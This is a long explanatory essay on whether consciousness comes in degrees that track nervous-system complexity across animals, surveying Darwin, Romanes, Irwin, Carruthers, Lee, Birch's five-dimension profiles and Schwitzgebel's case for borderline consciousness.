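# Consciousness as a Matter of Degree: Does It Track Brain Complexity Across Living Things?

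## What the graded view claims

According to the graded view, consciousness is a process brains carry out, and a creature has more or less of it depending on how complex its nervous system is. Consciousness would therefore form a continuum across animals and perhaps across all life. Biologists have held versions of this view since Charles Darwin's time. The main rival view is that a creature either has consciousness or lacks it, with no degrees in between. Other critics accept every fact about brains that advocates of the graded view rely on, but deny that those facts explain why anyone feels anything.

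"Consciousness" here means phenomenal consciousness, or felt experience, such as how coffee tastes to the person drinking it or how a bruised shin aches. A creature is conscious in this sense if there is something it is like to be that creature. There is presumably nothing it is like to be a kettle, even though it whistles when the water boils. This test comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's 1974 essay "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?", which *Illuminating consciousness* (2026) credits with shaping modern thinking about animals.

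Being awake is different from having experiences, since a sleeping person can have a vivid dream of falling. In vertebrates, a diffuse network of neurons spreading from the brain stem keeps the animal awake. Louis Irwin, a biologist at the University of Texas at El Paso and a leading recent advocate of the graded view, treats this network as necessary for sensory awareness but not as the source of what the animal experiences, in *Renewed Perspectives on the Deep Roots and Broad Distribution of Animal Consciousness* (2020).

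Felt experience also differs from intelligence. A creature needs no intelligence to feel a toothache, and a practised driver can steer through a familiar town with little awareness of doing so. Many researchers follow the philosopher Ned Block in using a separate term, access consciousness, for information that a creature can use to reason, choose and act. Cabral-Calderin, Hechavarria and Melloni (2025), in *Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness*, suppose that access builds on felt experience, so that signs of access are also signs of feeling, though they allow that feeling might occur without access. Felt experience does not require thoughts about oneself either. A filmgoer absorbed in a chase scene feels alarm without reflecting that she is the one feeling it. Perera Molligoda Arachchige, Svet and Svet (2026), in *Consciousness in the Brain*, class self-consciousness as a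 higher-order capacity that some conscious states may lack.

### Four separate claims

The graded view combines four claims, and a person can accept some of them while rejecting others.

The process claim is that consciousness is something a nervous system does, rather than an object or substance inside it. Irwin suspects that people fall into yes-or-no thinking because they picture consciousness as a thing, and a thing either exists or doesn't. In an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik breaks the story of stepping on a tack into 24 steps, which include the firing of damage receptors in the foot, the spread of the signal through the brain, the cry of "Ouch" and a resolution never to use tacks again. Theorists would disagree about the step at which the pain became conscious. One who identifies consciousness with the wide broadcasting of information would choose step 14,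 one who requires a thought about the experience would choose step 15, and one who insists on speech would choose step 17. Tomasik thinks any single cutoff looks arbitrary, because neurons on both sides of it pass signals in much the same way. Even if he is right about pain, a process can still be all or nothing, just as an engine is either running or not at any moment.

The degree claim, that one creature or one state of the same creature can be more conscious than another, needs its own support. Irwin appeals to clinical observation and ordinary experience, in which human consciousness ranges from marginal awareness to full, focused attention. Degree of consciousness is different from how much a creature perceives or how clever it is. A peregrine falcon sees farther than a person, but nobody concludes from this alone that the falcon is more conscious.

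The complexity claim ties the degree of consciousness to the nervous system. Irwin words it as a correlation between degrees of consciousness and the complexity of an animal's brain. A correlation of that sort could hold even if complexity were not what produced the difference. The degree claim could also be true without it: a drowsy person may be less conscious than an alert one, although she has the same neurons in both states. (Whether her brain has become less complex depends on what "complex" means, which turns out to be a large part of the difficulty.)

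The last claim, the continuum claim, is that living things form a series in consciousness with no break between those that have a little and those that have a lot. Versions of the claim differ in how many living things they cover. Irwin (2024), in *Growing Confidence and Remaining Uncertainty About Animal Consciousness*, considers only animals with nervous systems. He regards it as a logical possibility that all animals are conscious, but stipulates that consciousness requires some minimal level of neural complexity, so his continuum has a lower limit. He also allows that abrupt jumps in degree may separate some lineages, which does not quite fit the idea of a continuum. *Illuminating consciousness* covers a much wider range, with a figure that sets out levels of consciousness from single-celled organisms to humans.

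A person can think brain complexity matters to consciousness and still reject the continuum. *The evolution of human-type consciousness* (2025) hypothesizes that many mammals share the brain structures from which human consciousness grew, but that it appeared only after brains crossed a threshold of complexity and intensity. On this view, complexity matters a great deal because it helps determine whether this kind of consciousness appears at all.

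### Darwin, Romanes and Irwin

Advocates still repeat a phrase from Darwin's *The Descent of Man* (1871), which describes the mental gap between humans and the higher animals as great but "certainly one of degree and not of kind". Darwin argued that memory, attention, curiosity, reason and other powers on which people pride themselves exist in other animals, sometimes in an early form and sometimes well developed. This thesis concerns the mental abilities of the higher animals, and does not amount to a claim that felt experience diminishes gradually across all living things. Darwin was unsure about self-consciousness. He wondered whether an old dog with a good memory might look back on the pleasures of the hunt, and he admitted that he could not say at what age a child begins to reflect on its own existence, or where in the scale of organisms that power begins.

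George Romanes, a naturalist to whom Darwin had given his manuscripts on psychology, applied the idea to consciousness itself in *Mental Evolution in Animals* (1883), writing that it admits of "numberless degrees of intensity". He pointed out that anyone who has fainted slowly, or gone under an anaesthetic by stages, remembers the peculiar feeling of consciousness slipping away. His chart of mental evolution shows consciousness as a broad band that begins with the first nervous reflexes and ends where animals start to associate ideas. Jellyfish and their relatives are at the bottom of the band, with only the raw material of consciousness. Starfish and sea urchins are higher, and segmented worms are higher still, level with the newborn child.

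Romanes rejected the simple claim that complexity determines consciousness. Human reflexes can involve intricate systems of nerve and muscle and still go on without consciousness, so he concluded that "mere complexity" could not be enough. He proposed instead that consciousness depends on delay. The cerebral hemispheres take longer to respond when a person has to perceive a stimulus than the lower centres take to complete a reflex. For example, an experienced sportsman raises his gun almost unconsciously the moment a bird rises, while a novice loses a second taking in the situation. In Romanes's account, consciousness accompanies this delay, while the brain works out a response for which it has no ready-made route. Complexity matters only so far as it causes this kind of delay. Romanes wrote that he was "totally in the dark" about whether the brain activity involved produces consciousness.

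Irwin presents his position as a return to Darwin and his contemporaries. They are a sound precedent for the claim that consciousness comes in degrees, but a much weaker one for the claim that it tracks complexity, given what Romanes wrote about reflexes. Following a 2022 collection he co-edited, Irwin defines consciousness as the process by which an animal has perceptual and emotional experience, "arising from the material substrate of a nervous system". He means this to be broad, and he counts an animal with minimal awareness as minimally conscious. But the definition excludes plants and microbes simply by requiring a nervous system, so it is not evidence that they feel nothing.

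Irwin finds that all hypotheses about what consciousness is for share the core idea that it helps an animal make the best use of the information available to it. He describes the ability to use information well, combine it with memory and focus on what matters for survival as "a biological capability susceptible to favorable natural selection". That is plausible, but the ability can be described without mentioning feeling. His statement therefore supports the view that natural selection helped shape felt experience only if the ability and feeling go together, as he thinks they do.

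Irwin also reports three rough grades of consciousness common in comparative psychology. The lowest is primary consciousness, which covers sensory awareness and, for some authors, feelings such as fear or pleasure. It requires some arousal but no rich content. Self-awareness is the next grade. The highest is metacognition, or knowledge of one's own knowledge, as when a quiz contestant passes on a question because she can tell she doesn't know the answer. When Irwin writes of consciousness in animals, he means only the primary kind unless he says otherwise.

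Each step up these grades adds something new to be aware of, first oneself and then one's own knowledge. This is different from being conscious to a higher degree, since an animal could lack both additions and still feel pain as intensely as any human does. The boundaries between grades have also changed. In 2020 self-awareness was a grade of its own, but by 2024 Irwin was listing a sense of self among the minimum features of all conscious experience, meaning only the ability to tell one's own body apart from the outside world.

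### Three meanings of "more complex"

When researchers call one nervous system more complex than another, they may mean that it has more neurons, that its neurons have a richer organisation, or that its activity is more varied while remaining coordinated. Nervous systems may rank differently depending on the measure.

Irwin puts the bee at about a million neurons and amphibians, like fishes and reptiles, in the tens of millions, so a frog has far more neurons than a bee. Their organisation is harder to compare. Irwin follows the neurobiologists Todd Feinberg and Jon Mallatt in treating complexity largely as hierarchy, which increases with more levels, more and better specialised parts at each level, or more interaction between levels. A bee has dedicated learning centres called mushroom bodies, and many insects show behaviour well beyond simple reflexes. Amphibians lack the main circuits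 that, in mammals, relay sensory signals through the thalamus to the upper forebrain. The frog might still rank higher on organisation, but its larger neuron count does not establish that.

Darwin thought the large human brain was closely connected to human mental powers. But he also noted that ants manage their varied instincts and affections with cerebral ganglia smaller than a quarter of a small pin's head, and he called the ant's brain "perhaps more marvellous than the brain of man".

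Activity can change while the number and organisation of neurons stay fixed. A patient going under a general anaesthetic keeps her neurons and nearly all of their connections, but their activity changes and her experience fades. Complex activity here means activity that is both varied and coordinated. A stadium crowd chanting one word is only coordinated, while the same crowd chatting in small groups is only varied. Integrated information theory, which assigns consciousness a quantity, builds on a similar pairing of differentiation with unity. Evidence from anaesthesia therefore bears on activity, and gives no direct reason to think that a species with more neurons is more conscious than one with fewer.

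### Degree, kind and vagueness

Two hot cups of tea differ in degree if one is hotter than the other. A magnet and a lump of chalk differ in kind, since only the magnet attracts iron. Vagueness is different from both and involves borderline cases, such as a head that is neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald. A borderline case of consciousness would be a creature or state that is neither determinately conscious nor determinately not conscious.

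Degrees and vague boundaries can each occur without the other, though people often treat them as the same thing. Speed comes in degrees, but the line between standing still and moving is sharp. Life seems to be the reverse: a whale is no more alive than a bacterium, yet whether a virus is alive has no clear answer. So even a proof that mammals are more conscious than fish would leave open whether any animal is a borderline case, and the existence of borderline cases would not show that clearly conscious animals differ in degree.

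People can also mistake ignorance for vagueness. Nobody is certain whether a crab feels pain, but the question may still have a definite answer. Romanes called the rise of consciousness "probably so gradual, and certainly so undefined to observation" that any attempt to draw a line would fail. He was certain only about what observers can detect, and their failure to find a line is weak evidence that no line exists.

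### The continuity hypothesis in 2025 and 2026

Cabral-Calderin and colleagues give the fullest recent statement of the graded view. They endorse what they call the continuity hypothesis, which they trace to Darwin, Romanes and the psychologist Lloyd Morgan. It holds that both felt experience and access consciousness lie on a spectrum across species, and that complex forms build on more basic capacities for experience. They adopt this as an assumption to guide research, and they also assume that many animals, including distant relatives of humans, have some form of consciousness suited to their bodies and surroundings.

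Their own examples are hard to fit on a single scale. They suggest that some fish, cephalopods (octopuses, squid and their kin) or insects might have high phenomenal consciousness but limited access consciousness. Later in the same article they recommend describing each species by a profile with five dimensions, including perceptual richness and continuity over time, rather than placing it on one line. Veit (2023), in *The Explanandum*, uses the same five dimensions and writes that consciousness comes in "varieties and degrees", as complex biological traits do. This position is more careful than a ladder of species, but it is also different, because five separate scores do not give an overall ranking unless someone decides how to weigh them.

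Other recent authors are bolder. *A philosophical treatise on information, consciousness, and the architecture of perceived reality* (2026) argues that vertebrates share the relevant neurochemistry, so anyone who believes in a categorical difference among them must explain how the same machinery could produce it. That is a fair demand, though the same substance can differ in kind under slightly different conditions, as water does just above and just below its freezing point. Laurenzi, Raffone and Ehret (2025), in *Animal consciousness*, an editorial introducing a collection of papers, see a clear shift in the field towards "pluralistic and graded approaches". They also report a warning from one contributor, Gutfreund, that neural and behavioural data alone cannot settle questions about subjective experience. Much of this research starts by assuming continuity, and most authors who do so don't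 claim to have demonstrated it.

Gutfreund's warning is close to what the philosopher David Chalmers named the hard problem, the question of why experience accompanies any physical or functional process at all. Accepting gradual evolution does not answer this question. According to *Plant cognition after Darwin* (2026), the physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond praised *The Descent of Man* and granted that mind had developed through countless generations, but still argued in 1872 that material conditions could never explain sensation.

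## Whether consciousness can come in degrees at all

Some philosophers think it makes no sense to say that one creature or state is more conscious than another. In their view, someone who calls a dog more conscious than a snail is either confused or talking about something other than felt experience, such as alertness or the range of things an animal notices. If they are right, consciousness has no degrees for neural complexity to track, and no brain scan or neuron count could support the graded view.

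### Membership of the United Nations

The best-known version of the objection came out of a dispute about how to classify patients with severe brain injuries. Clinicians place these patients on a scale of levels of consciousness, with deep coma at the bottom, normal alert wakefulness at the top, and the minimally conscious state, in which a patient gives slight or intermittent signs of awareness, in between. In *Are There Levels of Consciousness?* (2016), Tim Bayne, Jakob Hohwy and Adrian Owen argued against this scale. On their account, to be conscious is to have a subjective point of view, which is like belonging to the United Nations. A country is either a member or not, and paying more or speaking more often doesn't make it a member to a greater degree.

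A sedated patient may notice little more than a voice and some pressure on her arm. Bayne and colleagues would say that she is conscious of fewer things than the nurse beside her, but no less conscious. In Monash University's *Changing our understanding of consciousness*, Hohwy said, "You're always either conscious or not conscious," and added that what varies is how much a person is conscious of and what she does with it. A doctor who accepted this would try to find out what an injured man is conscious of, such as whether he hears his family's voices or only noise, instead of asking how conscious he is.

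*Do we need a theory-based assessment of consciousness* suggested in 2014 that levels of consciousness seem obvious because observers watch a patient's wakefulness rise and fall and mistake it for consciousness rising and falling. From the inside, a person is either aware of something or not, and only the amount of content changes. On this account, what the person in Romanes's example of the slow faint remembers as consciousness slipping away would be sights and sounds dropping out one after another until none remained. This is possible, but introspection is weak evidence for it, because somebody who is barely conscious can't describe her state at the time and may remember little of it later.

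Bayne and colleagues had a separate argument about ordering. *What does it mean for consciousness to be multidimensional?* (2024), a review of the debate, explains that they thought a person's overall conscious condition, or global state, varies in several respects. These include which contents get through to experience and what the person can do with them, such as report them or act on them. A state could be high in one respect and low in another. In a 2018 paper, Bayne and Olivia Carter gave the example of psychedelic drugs, which seem to make perception and imagination richer while impairing attention and will. It is hard to say whether someone in that condition is more or less conscious than a sober person.

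The two arguments need separate answers. If consciousness is like membership, it has no degrees, even if all global states can be ranked. A single scale also has a problem if global states can't be ranked, whether or not consciousness is like membership.

### Seeing a sign in fog

In a 2016 reply, Peter Fazekas and Morten Overgaard agreed that global states vary in several respects, but thought Bayne and colleagues had missed a simpler way in which consciousness is graded, since a person can be more or less aware of one particular thing. A driver who makes out a road sign through fog is aware of it, but less fully than on a clear day. In later work, Fazekas and Overgaard proposed that such awareness varies in intensity, specificity and stability over time, which they matched respectively with the strength, precision and duration of the neural signal.

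This proposal is appealing because it connects something felt with something measurable, though the connection may be less direct than its proponents hoped. Anna Anzulewicz and Michał Wierzchoń pointed out in 2018 that attention alters perception differently at different stages of processing, and that expectation and past experience also affect what a person sees.

In *Response to Fazekas and Overgaard*, Bayne, Hohwy and Owen (2016) gave an answer that did not depend on such details. They held that fog changes the quality of what the driver perceives when she looks at the sign, but doesn't reduce the degree to which she has a point of view.

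It is hard to see what experiment could settle this, because both sides agree about what the driver sees and mostly about what her brain is doing. They disagree about whether a difference in experience is a difference in consciousness or only in what she is conscious of. According to the review, anyone who believes in degrees has to assume that at least some variation in experience is variation in consciousness itself. They must also assume that this variation is graded. Bayne and colleagues reject the first assumption for perception, though their UN comparison illustrates that position more than it supports it.

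Even if Fazekas and Overgaard are right, that would lend little support to the graded view, because being more aware of one thing, as a sharp-eyed falcon might be, is different from being more conscious overall.

### Carruthers and the missing fact

Peter Carruthers, a philosopher at the University of Maryland, argues that any given mental state is either felt or not felt, with nothing in between. In *The Negative Semantic Argument*, a post on The Brains Blog, he grants that people can be partly awake and that perception can be faint, as when a patient going under an anaesthetic hears only a mumble of voices. But he says it is still "definitely, determinately, like something to be only partially awake".

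Carruthers combines this with global workspace theory, according to which information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely to the systems that report, reason, remember and decide. He identifies felt experience with broadcast perceptual content, such as the exact shade of a tomato, which a person can see without having a word for it. He thinks the broadcast in humans is also all or nothing, so for humans the theory agrees with the intuition. Neural activity either crosses a threshold and spreads suddenly across the brain, or it fails to.

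According to Carruthers, the human broadcast is defined partly by the systems that receive it, and other species have these systems in varying forms or lack them. *The problem of animal consciousness* (Carruthers, 2017), a set of slides for a workshop at New York University, lists verbal report, awareness of one's own mental states, executive control, long-term memory and sustained emotional reactions. A monkey may resemble a human in some of these and a crow in others. Animals' broadcasting can therefore be more or less like the human kind, but Carruthers has ruled out experience that is more or less felt.

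Carruthers avoids the problem by denying that there is any fact of the matter about whether a monkey, a salmon or a honeybee has felt experience. In his view, a scientist who knew everything about how the salmon's brain is organised and what it does would have nothing left to find out, and calling the salmon conscious would merely be a decision about how to use the word. He accepts the same conclusion for human infants and some adults with brain damage.

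Carruthers looked for a natural place to draw the line. One proposal would count an animal's state as conscious if it resembles human broadcasting more than it resembles unconscious human processing, as in sleepwalking. But many animal states may not be much like either. A similar rule for colors would count any shade closer to pure red than to pure blue as red, including orange. The proposal also needs an agreed measure of overall similarity between minds, and Carruthers doubts that there is one to discover.

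*The Positive Semantic Argument*, also on The Brains Blog, reaches the same conclusion from the way people think about their own experience. Carruthers imagines a house-hunter in a new city who exclaims that this is the sort of neighbourhood to live in but can't say what sort it is. Another neighbourhood is of that sort if she would react to it in the same way. Suppose she then attends to her headache and asks whether a monkey ever has a state like *this*. By the same test, it does if, given her dispositions to judge, it would judge "yes, like this". But a monkey with those dispositions could reflect on its own experiences and would no longer be the animal she was asking about, so the test gives no result for the monkey as it is.

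Both arguments rest on Carruthers's denial of qualia, meaning intrinsic felt properties beyond what a state represents and does. If such properties existed, a monkey's state would either have one or lack one. Eric Thomson, commenting on *The Negative Semantic Argument*, objected that cats might be conscious even if no human could know what their experience is like, so we could conclude only that we don't know. Carruthers replied that this assumes the kind of extra property he denies. His reply is consistent, but it also means that anyone who is surer that a newborn feels a needle than that global workspace theory fully explains consciousness has a reason to give up the theory.

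A more damaging criticism accepts much more of what Carruthers says. In *Global workspace theory and animal consciousness* (2020), the philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that Carruthers applies a double standard to two ordinary convictions about experience: that it doesn't come in degrees, and that a creature either definitely has it or definitely doesn't. Carruthers holds that no scientific discovery could overturn the first, yet he gives up the second. Birch expects that, if science ever forces a revision, people will accept degrees of experience sooner than they will accept that there is nothing to find out about animal consciousness. He adds that felt experience may depend on a core broadcasting mechanism that many species fully share, whatever systems receive the broadcast, in which case people could keep both convictions.

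Birch's criticism seems right. If experience is a kind of broadcasting, and that kind of broadcasting varies by degree across species, it is natural to infer that experience does too. Carruthers came close to this in his slides, where he allowed that the concept of consciousness might be all or none while the property it picks out is not. He still objected that there is no single measure of similarity and that nothing fixes the zero point. These are serious problems for anyone who wants to rank species, but they are the ordering problem again and don't support the idea that experience must be all or nothing.

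### Bent wires

The philosopher Andrew Lee has done the most to defend the view that consciousness comes in degrees against the charge that the idea is confused. In *Degrees of Consciousness*, Lee (2023) argues that the main objections fail, partly because of how certain adjectives work.

Lee thinks that if consciousness is graded, having any of it at all makes a creature conscious, just as the slightest bend makes a wire bent. One wire can still be more bent than another. Linguists call adjectives like "bent" minimal-standard adjectives, because anything above zero qualifies. "Tall" works differently, since everybody has some height but only people above a vague and shifting standard count as tall.

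This greatly weakens the argument from the barely awake patient. It definitely feels like something to be her, just as a slightly bent wire is definitely bent, and she may still be less conscious than the surgeon. Hohwy's remark that a person is always either conscious or not is also compatible with degrees. But the patient's case doesn't show that consciousness is like bentness rather than UN membership. A wire can be more bent because its angle can be larger, and UN membership has no corresponding quantity. Anyone who believes that consciousness comes in degrees has to say what in consciousness corresponds to the angle.

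Lee asks what would make a graded property count as degrees of consciousness. It isn't enough that conscious people have the property to different degrees, since they also differ in height. Nor is it enough that the property is graded and has something to do with experience. According to the review, Lee uses shapes to draw a further distinction. A box extends in three dimensions, but its volume is a single quantity, and having a certain number of sides doesn't come in degrees at all. Similarly, experiences might vary in a dozen respects while consciousness itself varies in only one, or in none.

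Lee concludes that whether consciousness comes in degrees depends on which theory of consciousness is true, and that most theories imply that it does. If consciousness is some quantity in the brain, and that quantity can be larger or smaller, then a creature with more of it is more conscious. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with such a quantity. But the fact that most theories imply degrees is not much evidence that degrees exist. Many quantities in the brain vary continuously, and a theorist looking for the physical basis of consciousness was always likely to pick one of them.

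Critics have claimed that "conscious", in the sense of felt experience, can never be modified by words like "more" or "slightly". In *The Gradability of 'Conscious'*, Lee and Mankowitz (2026) argue that it sometimes can, and that it then behaves like "bent". They acknowledge that both sides need to explain why competent English speakers disagree about whether it makes sense to ask if consciousness comes in degrees. They also address the fact that many graded phrases built on "what it's like" sound wrong, such as "there is more something it is like to be a dog than a snail".

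Silva and Siscoe (2025), in *Awareness by Degree*, find that "aware that" passes all the standard tests for a graded expression. For example, one skater can be more aware than another that the ice is thin. But being aware of a fact is different from having a feeling. In his IAI News essay *Does Consciousness Come in Degrees?*, the philosopher William Lycan thinks the answer depends on which sense of "conscious" is meant. He regards perception as plainly graded.

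This grammar makes it hard to dismiss degrees of consciousness as outright nonsense, but it doesn't prove that they exist, since people also say "more unique". It also doesn't solve the ordering problem.

### Five dimensions

Birch, Schnell and Clayton (2020) argue in *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness* that the question of whether a human is more conscious than an octopus "barely makes sense", because any single scale would leave out important variation. They suggest describing each species by a profile along five dimensions instead.

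Perceptual richness is the level of detail with which an animal consciously perceives things. It has to be assessed separately for each sense, since elephants probably have much richer experiences of smell than humans do, but less detailed visual ones. Visual richness itself includes how much the animal takes in at once, how fine a difference it notices, and how well it sorts what it sees into categories. Keen discrimination alone doesn't establish rich experience, because it can occur without conscious perception. People with blindsight report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, yet can still use information from that part to guide their actions.

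Evaluative richness concerns how good or bad things feel. An animal scores high if it weighs many things at once and responds to small differences among them. An animal that scores low might register only large changes, such as serious injury or the arrival of food.

Integration at a time, or unity, is the extent to which everything an animal experiences belongs to one point of view. Healthy adult humans are highly unified. Surgeons have sometimes treated patients by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres joining the two halves of the brain. Some of these patients will name an object shown on their right while their left hand draws a different object shown on their left. Birds naturally lack a corpus callosum, and Birch and colleagues raise the possibility that every bird is a pair of subjects working closely together. They also raise the possibility that an octopus, whose arms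 have some independence from its brain, has two points of view or even nine. They stress that current evidence settles neither case.

Integration across time covers two different abilities. Over fractions of a second, human experience is continuous, so a person watching leaves in the wind sees them move without inferring the motion from a series of stills. Over longer stretches, people relive the past and imagine the future. An animal with a low score might experience a series of separate moments.

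Self-consciousness is awareness of oneself as distinct from the world. The simplest form requires only that an animal register some experiences as coming from its own body and others as coming from outside. A more sophisticated form is awareness of one's body as an object that lasts through time. The most sophisticated form is awareness of oneself as the subject of a stream of experiences. Birch and colleagues credit humans with this form and find very little evidence of it in other animals.

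The dimensions only have to be distinct from one another. An animal could, for instance, be aware of itself as the subject of fragmented experiences, or have a smooth flow of experience with no sense of self. Two dimensions can still be statistically correlated, and Birch and colleagues would regard such a correlation as an interesting finding.

Experiments provide evidence about each dimension, but there are no agreed units for measuring them. The published profiles of elephants, corvids (crows and their relatives) and cephalopods are conjectures that illustrate the method. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* (2025) applied the scheme to a single family of birds and still found precise values hard to assign. Researchers also don't agree that there are five dimensions. *All animals are conscious in their own way* reports that Leonard Dung and Albert Newen use ten. According to the 2024 review,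 researchers currently have no way to establish what counts as a dimension of consciousness, and its author considers this more pressing than the problem of combining dimensions.

### Two invented animals

Suppose these difficulties were solved and every dimension had a score from 0 to 1. The scores below are invented and do not describe any real species.

| Dimension | Animal A | Animal B |
|---|---|---|
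| Perceptual richness | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Evaluative richness | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Integration at a time | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Integration across time | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Self-consciousness | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| **Average with equal weights** | **0.38** | **0.52** |
| **Average with 0.7 on perceptual richness and 0.075 on each of the others** | **0.71** | **0.51** |

If all five dimensions are weighted equally, at 0.2 each, B is more conscious than A. If perceptual richness gets a weight of 0.7 instead, A is more conscious than B, and by a wider margin. The ranking flips when the weight on perceptual richness passes about 0.41, provided the other four dimensions share the remaining weight equally. The scores give no reason to choose 0.2 over 0.7.

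Even equal weighting assumes that a step of 0.1 in perceptual richness is worth as much as a step of 0.1 in self-consciousness, and nobody knows how to make that comparison. Birch and colleagues hope for tests that would rank species on each dimension, but a ranking wouldn't even provide such steps, because it gives the order of the species without the distances between them. Averaging those ranks would be like deciding which of two people is better overall from their finishing places in a sprint and a chess tournament.

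Some animals can still be ranked on a single scale. A third animal, C, with scores of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 would be below both A and B on every dimension, so it would rank last under any set of positive weights. Lee and others have used such cases against the ordering objection. Comparisons of health work in much the same way. If one man has higher cholesterol and another has higher blood pressure, there may be no definite answer to which is healthier, but a man who is worse on every count is plainly less healthy. Similarly, there could be a definite answer to which species is more conscious for some pairs but not for others.

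If the five dimensions varied independently and no two animals tied, one member of a randomly chosen pair would score higher on all five in only 1 of 16 cases. With ten dimensions, the figure is 1 in 512. Lee considers the possibility that consciousness varies along a very large number of dimensions, in which case almost no two creatures could be compared in this way.

In real animals, though, the five dimensions may well go together, which could help the graded view. If more complex nervous systems brought higher scores on all five, species would fall close to a line, and the choice of weights would hardly matter. Whether they do is an empirical question, and the early guesses don't favor a single ranking. Birch and colleagues suspect that mammals have more unified experience than birds, based on the corpus callosum, which birds lack. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* finds that corvids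 stand out in integration across time, even compared with humans. If both are right, a crow and many mammals would be like A and B.

### More experience, or more consciousness?

Even a well-chosen set of weights would not resolve the UN objection. Bayne and colleagues could accept all five dimensions and every score as a description of what conscious animals experience, and still deny that any animal is more conscious than another.

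People often describe being conscious as having the lights on inside. In *The Light & the Room*, Lee points out that this might mean the light, which is whatever makes a creature feel some way at all, or the lit room, which is what being that creature feels like. Richer perception seems to put more furniture in the room. Whether that amounts to more consciousness depends on which of the two "consciousness" refers to, and both uses are common.

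Some of the five dimensions are easier to treat as amounts of consciousness than others. Someone floating in a dark, silent tank experiences much less variety than someone walking through a street market, and it isn't absurd to say that the person in the tank has less consciousness. Self-consciousness fits badly, since an experience can be intense without it. Unity is an even odder fit. If an octopus really had nine points of view, it would score very low on integration because it housed nine subjects, and it seems arbitrary to count that as less consciousness.

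The same reasoning applies to people. If richer perception means more consciousness, a woman who loses her sense of smell becomes slightly less conscious, and someone with a trained palate is more conscious while eating than other people are. The review's author worries that a scale of consciousness could support the view that less intelligent people are less conscious, because intelligence tests measure abilities, such as working memory, that some researchers tie closely to the contents of consciousness. Such a view could affect how people are treated, since judgements about moral status often depend on judgements about consciousness.

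These cases are a reason not to treat richness as an amount of consciousness by default, but a sufficiently good theory could overturn intuitions about octopuses and dinner guests. Advocates of the graded view need such a theory to explain what consciousness is a quantity of and why having more of that quantity means being more conscious. According to the review, integrated information theory is the only major theory that gives a quantity of consciousness a prominent place, and that quantity doesn't correspond to perceptual richness, self-consciousness or any other particular feature of experience.

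## The argument from gradual evolution

Advocates of the graded view often appeal to the history of life. Irwin argues that the anatomy and chemistry of nervous systems show no breaks over evolutionary time, and neither does adaptive behaviour, so he finds it implausible that consciousness suddenly emerged where there had been none. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2021), in *Gradualism and the Evolution of Experience*, develops the same thought with more care and makes it conditional on materialism, the view that minds are wholly physical. In steps, the argument runs:

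1. Nervous systems, senses and behaviour changed gradually over evolutionary time.
2. Whether an animal has felt experience depends entirely on its nervous system and what that system does.
3. If something depends entirely on things that change gradually, it changes gradually too.
4. Felt experience therefore did not appear suddenly.

Irwin also claims that awareness gained resolution and complexity as brains became larger and more complex, but this does not follow from the four steps.

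Few biologists would dispute step 1, as long as "gradually" doesn't mean at a constant rate, since evolution probably runs faster at some times than at others. Every animal alive today either has a recognisable nervous system or has none, but Godfrey-Smith thinks that nervous systems almost certainly arose in stages.

A dualist, who believes that experience is something over and above the physical body, would reject step 2. On this view, experience could have begun suddenly even though bodies changed gradually. Advocates of the graded view already hold that consciousness is a brain process, so they accept this step.

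Step 3 is false as a general rule, because a smooth change in one thing can produce a sharp change in another. A ball thrown upwards a little harder goes a little higher, but above a certain speed it never comes back to Earth. The argument therefore needs some reason to think that consciousness is different.

The conclusion is also ambiguous, since "suddenly" can mean quickly or sharply. A change that takes a thousand generations is quick by geological standards but may still include many unclear cases. If the boundary were perfectly sharp, some animal would have felt something although neither of its parents ever had. That would be strange but not impossible, and no fossil could show whether it happened.

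### Four options

The fullest case against a sharp boundary comes from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness*, who lists four possibilities, exactly one of which must be true:

- Nothing is conscious, perhaps because the concept carries false assumptions that nothing real could satisfy.
- Everything is conscious, down to single electrons.
- A sharp line separates conscious things from the rest. One species of toad might have just enough for consciousness while a nearly identical species falls short.
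- There is no sharp line, because some things are borderline cases of consciousness.

Schwitzgebel defends the view that consciousness has borderline cases. He sets aside the views that nothing is conscious and that everything is, which he finds very hard to believe but doesn't claim to refute. He also argues that people who hold these views usually still have to choose between a sharp boundary and a blurred one. Someone who thinks electrons are conscious must say which collections of particles are conscious too, unless she accepts that every collection is, however scattered. Someone who thinks nothing is conscious in the philosophers' sense will still want a word for whatever distinguishes a person in pain from a stone, and that distinction will be either sharp or blurred.

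He expects a blurry boundary mainly because nearly every scientific theory ties consciousness to something that comes in degrees. Global workspace theory ties it to the sharing of information across the brain. Jellyfish and snails use neural signals to coordinate their whole bodies, but it is unclear whether that is enough sharing to count. Other theories require flexible learning, without saying exactly how flexible it must be or how long a memory must last. Baldness is blurry in the same way, because it depends on the amount of hair and no single hair's loss makes a man bald. An electron in an atom, by contrast, is either in its lowest energy state or not (leaving aside complications from quantum theory).

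The comparison with baldness doesn't quite show that consciousness must have borderline cases. Weight varies continuously, yet a parcel either weighs more than a kilogram or it doesn't, and a materialist could identify consciousness with some equally exact quantity. She would then have to explain why, say, a brain rhythm of 39.13 cycles per second came with feeling and one of 39.12 did not. Leading theories don't explain this, which is a good reason to expect borderline cases but doesn't prove that they exist.

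### Ice and broken beams

Gradual causes sometimes have abrupt effects. Water, for example, changes little as it cools until it freezes. According to what Schwitzgebel calls the Perfectly Sharp Phase Transition View, consciousness arose in the same way, with brains changing gradually until one more connection made an animal conscious. *The evolution of human-type consciousness* proposed a similar threshold of complexity for mammals, though a threshold need not be perfectly sharp.

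Even changes that seem sudden, such as water freezing or a beam breaking, take time and pass through intermediate states. If consciousness had no borderline cases, even for a millisecond, it would have a sharper boundary than the biological processes it supposedly depends on.

Schwitzgebel then presents defenders of the sharp line with a dilemma. Freezing changes many properties of water at once, so a pond that could not support a coin becomes hard enough to bruise a toe. If consciousness appears as abruptly as ice does, memory, attention and the control of action should change abruptly with it, and he thinks the evidence is against this. Much does change when a person wakes, but people report dreams from both REM and non-REM sleep. Some patients apparently remain conscious under general anaesthesia, and different brain networks change at different times as the drug takes hold. Capacities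 vary roughly continuously across species. Nobody has found a moment in the development of a fetus or an infant when everything changes together.

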